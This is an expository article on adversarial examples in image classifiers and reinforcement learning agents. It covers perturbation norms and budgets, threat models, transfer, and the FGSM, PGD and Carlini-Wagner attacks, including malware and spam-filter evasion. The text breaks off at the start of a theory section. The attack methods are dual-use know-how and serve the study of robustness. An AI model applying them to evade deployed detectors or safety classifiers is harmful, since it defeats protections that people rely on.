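# Adversarial examples and brittle decisions in neural networks, from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

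## Classifiers, policies and small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network's output wrong. In the standard case, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts that most people would not notice, and the network then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. The term came into use around 2014, but *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice to 2004, when researchers got past spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. They could rewrite as much of a message as they liked, but the later work on images showed, surprisingly, that a very small change could be enough.

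A network is brittle when input changes that should not matter cause large changes in its decision. Adversarial examples are one form of brittleness, but fog or a worn sensor can also expose it without an attacker. Brittleness also occurs in networks that play games or steer robots, where each output is an action that affects what happens next.

### Images, labels and loss

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector x, a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The smallest step such a file can record is then 1/255, or about 0.004. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of this size in ten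 classes (aeroplanes, cats, ships and so on). ImageNet, the other common collection, has larger photographs, which are points in 150,528 dimensions at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels.

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one score for each class. Its label for the image is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, f is a chain of layers, and each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The network learns the weights, which researchers write together as θ.

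The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the error of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. It is small when the network gives the image its correct label and large when it does not. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a cat has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled images. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

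The same algorithm can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The weights stay fixed and the pixel values vary. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 components, one per value. If the component for some value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. That effect is negligible, but an attacker can change all 3,072 values and knows from the sign of each component which way to push it. Most methods of finding adversarial examples start from this gradient. It describes the loss for very small changes around x and becomes less reliable further away.

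The decision boundary between two classes i and j is the set of points where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). An attacker who wants a wrong label has to move x across a boundary, so the smallest adversarial change is the shortest move that crosses one. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) use the length of that move to measure how robust a network is at x. This length can be very small for most test images even if the network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

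### How small is a small change?

Let δ be the vector of changes, so that the altered image is x + δ. A norm gives δ a size, and different norms can disagree badly about the same change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (Some studies use an L0 measure instead, which counts how many pixels differ at all.)

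Suppose an attacker raises or lowers every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which adds a faint texture to the whole picture. The L-infinity norm of this change is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 norm is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Now suppose the attacker instead turns one black pixel white. Three values go from 0 to 1, so the L2 norm is √3, or about 1.73, and the L-infinity norm is 1, about thirty times larger than before. The two changes look very different but have almost the same L2 norm.

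The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make under a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, set the budgets that most later work has used: 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the L-infinity norm for ImageNet. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by about 0.009. The L-infinity budget for ImageNet allows each value to change half as much as the one for CIFAR-10, but the total change can be larger because the images have more values. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, more than three times the norm from changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

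*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image already discards differences that small. This argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight of those steps. The larger budget is justified because a person would still give the altered picture the same label, so any change in the network's label is a mistake.

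A norm is only a rough substitute for that judgement. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left doesn't change its content but can produce a large L2 distance. For some tasks, the size of the change doesn't matter. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, needs it to keep working but can add as much harmless code as they like. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but still defend using them. They argue that a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although resisting the small changes doesn't show that it will withstand the realistic attacks. Norm budgets also make claims of robustness precise enough to refute.

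### Worst case and average case

Ordinary test accuracy is an average over images as they come. Robust accuracy adds an opponent. It is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the worst change within the budget, so an image counts only if no permitted change can produce a wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same contrast in terms of loss. Ordinary training minimises

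E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. Robust training minimises

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum runs over every δ within the budget.

Computing that maximum exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack that finds a wrong label proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can only lower it. Other methods prove that an image is safe and so give lower bounds, though these are often far below the true value. To avoid overestimating robustness because of weak attacks, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each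 on the images for which the earlier ones found no wrong label.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), at a budget of 8/255, classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. About 1,830 of the 10,000 test images are therefore classified correctly only when unaltered. The best ordinary network he lists reaches 99.5 per cent on unaltered images. The two networks differ in design as well as in training, so the gap of 5.9 points is not purely due to training for robustness. Across the ranking, though, networks trained for robustness nearly always do worse on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Ordinary networks, however, have little protection against attack. Carlini and colleagues observe that an adversary can often reduce a network with better-than-human accuracy to the level of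 random guessing.

Random testing would miss most of these failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, and will probably conclude that the system never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure can find it. For classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues show that if the decision boundary is close to flat near x, random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, so very little of the noise moves the input towards it. A network can therefore keep the same label under visible random noise but change it after an adversarial change too small to see. The factor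 √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet one.

Tests on ordinary image faults such as blur, fog or compression also measure average-case performance. *RobustBench* scores them by plain accuracy averaged over the types and severities of fault, not by accuracy on the most harmful fault. A good score on these tests therefore does not imply good robust accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

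Computing the input gradient requires the network's weights, which an attacker may not have. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, its design and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just the final label. The number of queries is sometimes limited. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, for example that the target uses a published design, or which images its makers trained it on.

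Black-box attackers can estimate which way to change a pixel by making small changes to the input and observing the output. They can also build their own network, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the target. When an adversarial example made for one network also works against another, this is called transfer, and the attacker may not need to query the target at all.

Most published evaluations are white-box, even though few real attackers would have full access to the network. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, that full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of a defence. An older reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands every white-box attack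 within a budget also withstands the black-box ones, but the reverse isn't true, because hiding the weights makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Some need any wrong label, while others need a particular one, which is harder to produce. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems in robots and vehicles, concludes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

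### From labels to actions

A classifier's job ends with the label. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, has to keep choosing, and each choice affects what it faces next. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists its parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise, and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken action a in state s;
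- a reward function R, which attaches a number to each step;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It may assign one action to each state or give probabilities to several. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually discounted as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

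The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Computing it exactly is infeasible in most problems of interest. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained a neural network to estimate the action values of the best possible policy. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the input to such a network in Atari games as a short run of consecutive screen images. The network outputs one estimated value for each of the handful of available joystick moves, and the agent takes the move with the highest value.

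An agent that chooses actions from pixels is very close in form to a classifier. Its network computes a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Decision boundaries separate actions just as they separate labels, and a small change to the pixels can carry the agent across one. Mistakes differ in their consequences, however. When a classifier labels a cat as a ship, the answer is wrong and nothing further follows. When an agent moves its paddle up instead of down, the harm depends on the moment. If the ball is at the far side of the screen, the two actions may have almost the same true value and the switch does almost no harm, but if the ball is about to arrive, the switch can lose the point. The damage is the difference in true value between the two actions, which can range from zero to most of the value of the game.

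One altered action also leads the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached, where its estimates may be poor. An attacker can plan for this, making one change now to put the agent in a worse position later. The share of changed actions is therefore a weak measure of an agent's robustness, so researchers measure how far its return falls. In some studies, the attacker alters the agent's observations but not the true state. In others, the attacker is an opponent in the same game who makes only legal moves, so the agent's observations are accurate and there is no perturbation for a norm budget to limit.

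### Why the errors exist, and how much they matter

People often confuse the question of why adversarial examples exist with the question of what consequences they could have in deployed systems. A network that classifies nearly every natural image correctly can still fail on inputs very close to those images. The cause might be the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data, the way training works or how networks store what they have learned, and more than one of these explanations could be true. The consequences depend on who or what would expose a deployed system to such an input, and on what would happen if they did.

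Evidence about why adversarial examples exist is often not evidence about whether they are a practical threat. A proof that some class of networks must have adversarial examples does not show whether anyone has a motive to use them. A road sign that fools a car's camera is a practical problem whichever explanation is right.

The doubts about consequences are serious. Serban and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern for it. They also ask why an attacker should keep the change small when no human will check the input. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255, the standard budget, are so strong that even simple detectors pick them out almost perfectly. It also argues that results on images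 as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones. Both points weaken the benchmark as a model of a real attack. They matter less to the scientific question, because detecting that an image of a cat was altered does not explain why the classifier called it a ship.

Security is only one reason to care about adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues give two more. An adversary's best effort is a way to estimate how badly a system could fail through bad luck, and the gap between people and machines on altered images suggests that the two reach their decisions differently. How much the errors matter depends on which of these concerns one has. Spam filters face people who are paid to beat them, so the attacker's costs and alternatives matter a good deal. Those factors are irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether a network has learned what a cat is, and even a change that no real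 attacker would bother to make can be informative.

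## The first experiments on image classifiers and the linear explanation

Spam filters were among the first learned classifiers to face deliberate attack. A linear filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to too much. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Dalvi and colleagues with early work showing that a spammer could get past such a filter with a few carefully chosen edits. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the subject, the idea that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade was becoming popular around 2010.

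Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, attacked linear detectors and small neural networks that identified malicious PDF files from keyword counts. Their attack follows the gradient of the detector's score downhill in small steps. If a step takes the file too far from the original, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to corrupt the file, but five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary and the gradient gave the search no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones, the search could start and the networks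 failed much more often.

These attackers had to keep the file working, but nothing required the changes to be too small for a person to notice.

### The search for the smallest change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for barely visible changes to images that would make some of the best classifiers of the time mislabel them. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change δ with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network label x + δ as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

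The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced it with the loss for the label l and solved

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l)

over all changes that keep the pixel values valid. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves. The constant c is the price of changing the image. If it is high, δ stays small but the network may keep its old label, and if it is low, the label changes but δ is larger than it needs to be. They therefore repeated the search with different values of c. (The paper asks for the smallest c that produces the label l. That must be a slip, since the closest image comes from the largest c that still works.) The result is only approximate for neural networks, so an even smaller change may exist.

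Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, and on two other networks. One was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. The other was QuocNet, which had about a billion weights and had learned without labels from some 10 million YouTube images. They added a car detector on top of it. They report that for every image they tried on every network, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original.

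The paper shows photographs of various things that AlexNet labels "ostrich" after the change. The distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.0065 over 64 images. A typical value therefore moved by about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

On MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full distance from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but 51 per cent of them still got the right label. The changes found by the search had a distortion of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as large, and left no digits correctly labelled. The size of a change therefore matters much less than its direction. The ratio of 16 is of the same order as √784 = 28, the factor that separates random noise from the worst change when the decision boundary is nearly flat.

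### How well did the examples transfer?

Szegedy and colleagues then gave each MNIST network the adversarial examples made for the others. Three of the networks were linear classifiers that differed in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Two had two hidden layers each, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The last was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained first to reproduce its own input. The table gives the percentage of training images each network misclassified. The row for unaltered images, which comes from a separate table in the paper, is the baseline for the other rows.

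| Images altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
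| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| No network (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The paper concludes that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples fool other networks, but only part of the table supports this. The linear classifier with strong decay gets 21 to 25 per cent of the examples made for four of the other networks wrong, but it also gets 21.2 per cent of the unaltered images wrong, so these errors are weak evidence of transfer. Examples made for the 100-100 network fool the 200-200 network 6.6 per cent of the time and the autoencoder 2 per cent of the time. The highest error rates mostly come from examples made for the linear classifiers with medium and strong decay, and those examples also have the largest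 distortions.

The size of the distortion can't fully explain these errors, though. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1 causes no errors in the two networks with hidden layers, while examples of the same size made for the medium-decay classifier cause error rates of 35.9 and 27.3 per cent. Still, transfer between many pairs of networks was weak, partly because of the method. A search for the smallest change stops just past the first network's boundary, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still give the right label.

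All these networks had learned from the same images, so their shared mistakes might have come from that particular sample. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and altered the test images instead. With the smallest distortions that fooled the network they were made for, about 0.06, the altered images also fooled networks trained on the other half in 5.1 to 8.2 per cent of cases. Random noise of that size caused errors in about 2.4 per cent of cases.

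They then enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1 without altering their direction. Between 22 and 50 per cent of the examples made for a network trained on one half of the data now fooled a network trained on the other half, while noise caused less than 3 per cent errors. Between the two networks trained on the same half, the figures were 96 and 98 per cent. The training sample therefore had a large effect on which examples worked, but networks with no training images in common were still weak in many of the same directions. The exact percentages mean little because the experiment used only three networks.

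### Pockets of wrong answers

A network can label nearly every new image correctly even though each one has a misclassified image very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that this happens because adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. They compared them to the rational numbers. A randomly chosen real number is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

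Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the comparison into a classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational number, so it would score perfectly on random test numbers but have an adversarial example arbitrarily close to each of them. Such a classifier is possible, but the analogy does not explain why training would produce a network like it. Szegedy and colleagues offered the idea as a possible explanation and said they did not have a deep understanding of how often these errors occur.

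To see how much a network could magnify a small change, they also calculated an upper limit for each layer of AlexNet on the ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. The limits run from 2.75 to 11, and multiplied together they allow a change to grow nearly 800,000 times, leaving aside the layers that rescale the signal. A small product would prove that no adversarial examples exist within some distance, but a large one does not prove that they do, since no single image need come near the limit at every layer. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, call this part unpersuasive because the limit describes the whole network and not its behaviour near a given image. The notes also record a guess from the audience that the effect might be general in very high dimensions,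 where most points inside a region lie close to its surface.

### The linear argument

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. The MNIST results had already cast doubt on the view that extreme non-linearity was the cause, because the linear classifiers in the table have no hidden layers and were still fooled on every image.

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and adds a constant. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. Suppose the budget is ε in the L-infinity norm. Each term of the sum is then largest when the value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The best change is therefore

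δ = ε·sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the rise is εmn. (The paper prints the change as sign(w), without the ε, but its own total of εmn requires it.) The budget per pixel stays the same as n grows, while the effect on the score can grow in proportion to n.

An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If each value instead moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. The score then moves by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.015, which is smaller than the aligned shift by a factor of √n, or about 388. In a two-class logistic classifier, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 5.9 changes the odds by a factor of about 365,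 enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to about 0.024.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. For a small δ, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the change that raises the loss most within the budget is

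δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas L-BFGS runs a full optimisation.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9 per cent. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A budget of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, which is clearly visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15 per cent at ε = 0.1. Those images had been preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε isn't comparable with the later standard budget of 8/255.

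At these error rates, a straight step along the gradient's signs is usually enough to change the label. This fits the linear account well, but does not alone explain why the boundary is so close. Two other results bear more directly on the idea of pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's score for each class, the scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. If the pockets were as finely scattered as the rational numbers, the label would keep changing along such a line. They also trained an ensemble of twelve maxout networks from different random starting points, in case averaging cancelled out the quirks of each network. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1 per cent of adversarial examples when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9 per cent when it targeted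 only one.

The linear view may also explain transfer. If adversarial examples fill a broad region, a change made for one network only needs to point roughly along another network's gradient to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why they often agree on the wrong label. They tested this with the digits that the maxout network got wrong. When a linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template, agreed 54.3 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour causes a good part of transfer, but accepted that it leaves some shared mistakes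 unexplained.

### Adversarial training

Because FGSM is cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it during training. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version with L-BFGS and brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2 per cent, from 1.6 per cent with weight decay alone, but each example was expensive to make. The version with FGSM minimises

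½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

Half the loss comes from the original image and half from the altered one, and the alteration is recomputed from the current weights each time.

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error rate on MNIST FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. The error rate was 86.2 per cent when the noise moved each pixel up or down by ε, and 90.4 per cent when it moved each pixel by a random amount within that range. This is consistent with the arithmetic for random signs, since such noise hardly changes the score. Adversarial training also helped a little on ordinary digits. A larger maxout network had a test error of 1.14 per cent without it and an average of 0.782 per cent with it.

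The figure of 17.9 per cent understates the trained network's worst-case error. Examples made for the original network, without any knowledge of the trained one, fooled the trained network 19.6 per cent of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the trained network could have used those same examples, so its worst-case error was at least 19.6 per cent, and FGSM had missed some of the failures. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

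### Does the signal grow too?

Tanay and Griffin argued that a larger image is no easier to attack if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They accepted that the effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the original score w·x is a sum over the same inputs, so it grows in proportion too. The ratio between the two therefore stays the same.

They tested this on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and added a little noise to both sets. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its error rate was 2.7 per cent at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took a change with an L2 norm of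 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both changes have a root-mean-square size of about 0.16 per pixel, and the altered digits looked equally damaged.

The test is evidence against the claim that more dimensions alone make a classifier easier to fool. But its enlarged images contain no new information, since each new pixel is nearly a copy of its neighbours, so the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If a classifier instead drew on many weak cues that partly cancelled in a typical image, its score would grow more slowly than εmn, perhaps only as √n, and every added dimension would help the attacker. The argument therefore depends on how closely natural images line up with the weights, which cannot be determined from the formula or the enlarged digits. In either case, aligned changes still affect the score more than random noise does, by a factor of √n.

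Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class gave almost no weight to the left half and nearly equal weights to all 5,000 pixels on the right. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary requires changing every pixel on the right by about 0.5, which turns that half grey. A person would also place the resulting image halfway between the classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together do not guarantee adversarial examples.

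### Tilted boundaries

Their own explanation starts with how real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images barely vary without changing many labels, because almost no image lies far enough out in that direction to end up on the other side. But the tilt brings the boundary closer to all the images, and an attacker can move an image in that direction even though natural images barely vary in it.

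For linear classifiers, they measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of a reference boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes. This angle measures how strong the adversarial examples are. In one worked case, the images have a variance of 1 along a useful direction and of one millionth along a nearly empty one. Tilting the weight vector from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the nearly empty direction changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images, so test accuracy would barely change. By their formula for the flat case, the same tilt reduces a typical image's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was (cos 81° ÷ cos 9° ≈ 0.16).

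Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, controlled this angle on the task of telling 3s from 7s. The classifier's weight vector was about 4 degrees from the reference with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees from it with weak regularisation. In the weakly regularised case, the test error had also risen from its minimum, and much smaller changes fooled the classifier. In a version of the black-and-white problem with 5 per cent of the images replaced by noise, a classifier with no regularisation fitted every training image and had an angle of about 87 degrees. The changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like fine random noise, as they do for deep networks.

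From this resemblance, they conjectured that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting, through a non-linear form of tilting. They experimented only with linear classifiers, so this remained a guess. Transfer counts against the simplest version of it, because there is no obvious reason why boundaries overfitted to completely different sets of training images should share the same faults. They also found that regularisation loses its effect if the data are first rescaled so that every direction has the same variance. The classifier's test error was then only 1.5 per cent, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ in size altered its labels.

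The tilting and linearity explanations are partly compatible. Tilting can explain why the decision boundary lies close to the images, and near-linearity can explain why one gradient step reaches it so easily. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along directions of low variance.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

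Later attacks search harder than FGSM, and they fall into two families that ask different questions. One asks how small a change can be and still produce a given label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had set and solved

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ),

where g is a function that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the image the target label. The constant c now multiplies the term for the label, so the smallest value that succeeds gives about the closest image, and they found it by repeated halving of an interval.

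They compared seven choices of g. Cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had mostly used, was the worst and needed changes about three times as large on average as the best. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the target class's probability is tiny near the original image and about half a million times larger near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the search no longer keeps the change small. Their preferred g uses the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, or zero once the target class is ahead.

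Under the L0 and L2 measures, this attack found adversarial examples with two to ten times less distortion than the best earlier methods, and it succeeded on every image. On ImageNet, it could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. FGSM reached a randomly chosen target label on ImageNet in 2 per cent of cases, whatever the distortion limit, but it was designed for speed, and most of its reported successes are for the easier goal of producing any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner also measured the target class's raw score along the line from each image to its adversarial example. The score's correlation with a straight line was above 0.9 over 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which supports the claim that networks behave almost linearly over such short distances.

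The other family fixes the budget and asks how high the loss can go inside it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. FGSM is the case of a single step with α = ε, so it uses the first gradient for the whole distance. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, for example, the search can take dozens of steps and compute a new gradient at each, so it can follow a curved loss. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same method of stepping and projecting on PDF files, with a different measure of distance.

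The loss has many local maxima within the allowed perturbation size, and PGD might get stuck at a low one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima, but acknowledged that isolated higher ones could exist where such attacks don't find them. They also found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations were less aligned with that gradient. The linear explanation therefore describes the easiest way across the decision boundary better than it describes adversarial examples as a whole.

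Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, which they treated as a min-max problem of minimising the average worst-case loss. The inner problem is to find the worst δ for each image. For a linear classifier of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, this has an exact solution, because the worst change lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where b is the classifier's constant. Deep networks have no such formula, so at each training step PGD searches for a bad δ for every image in the batch, and the training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Training with FGSM does the same with a cruder search, which treats the loss as linear across the whole budget. Their best PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 46 per cent of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Training can only correct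 the errors that the search finds, so whether such a network is robust to every permitted change depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum.

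## Theory: the geometry of high-dimensional inputs

The linear explanation is that adversarial examples come from a property of neural networks, but around 2018 several groups looked for the cause in the space of inputs. They proved that for some kinds of data, any classifier with a modest error rate has errors close to most inputs, regardless of its design or training. The proofs use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all of the probability lies close to any region that is not too small.

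### Growing a small region

Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let E_η be the set of points within L2 distance η of E. An attacker who can move an input by at most η can reach an error from exactly the inputs in E_η. The theorems give a lower bound on the probability of E_η in terms of the probability of E.

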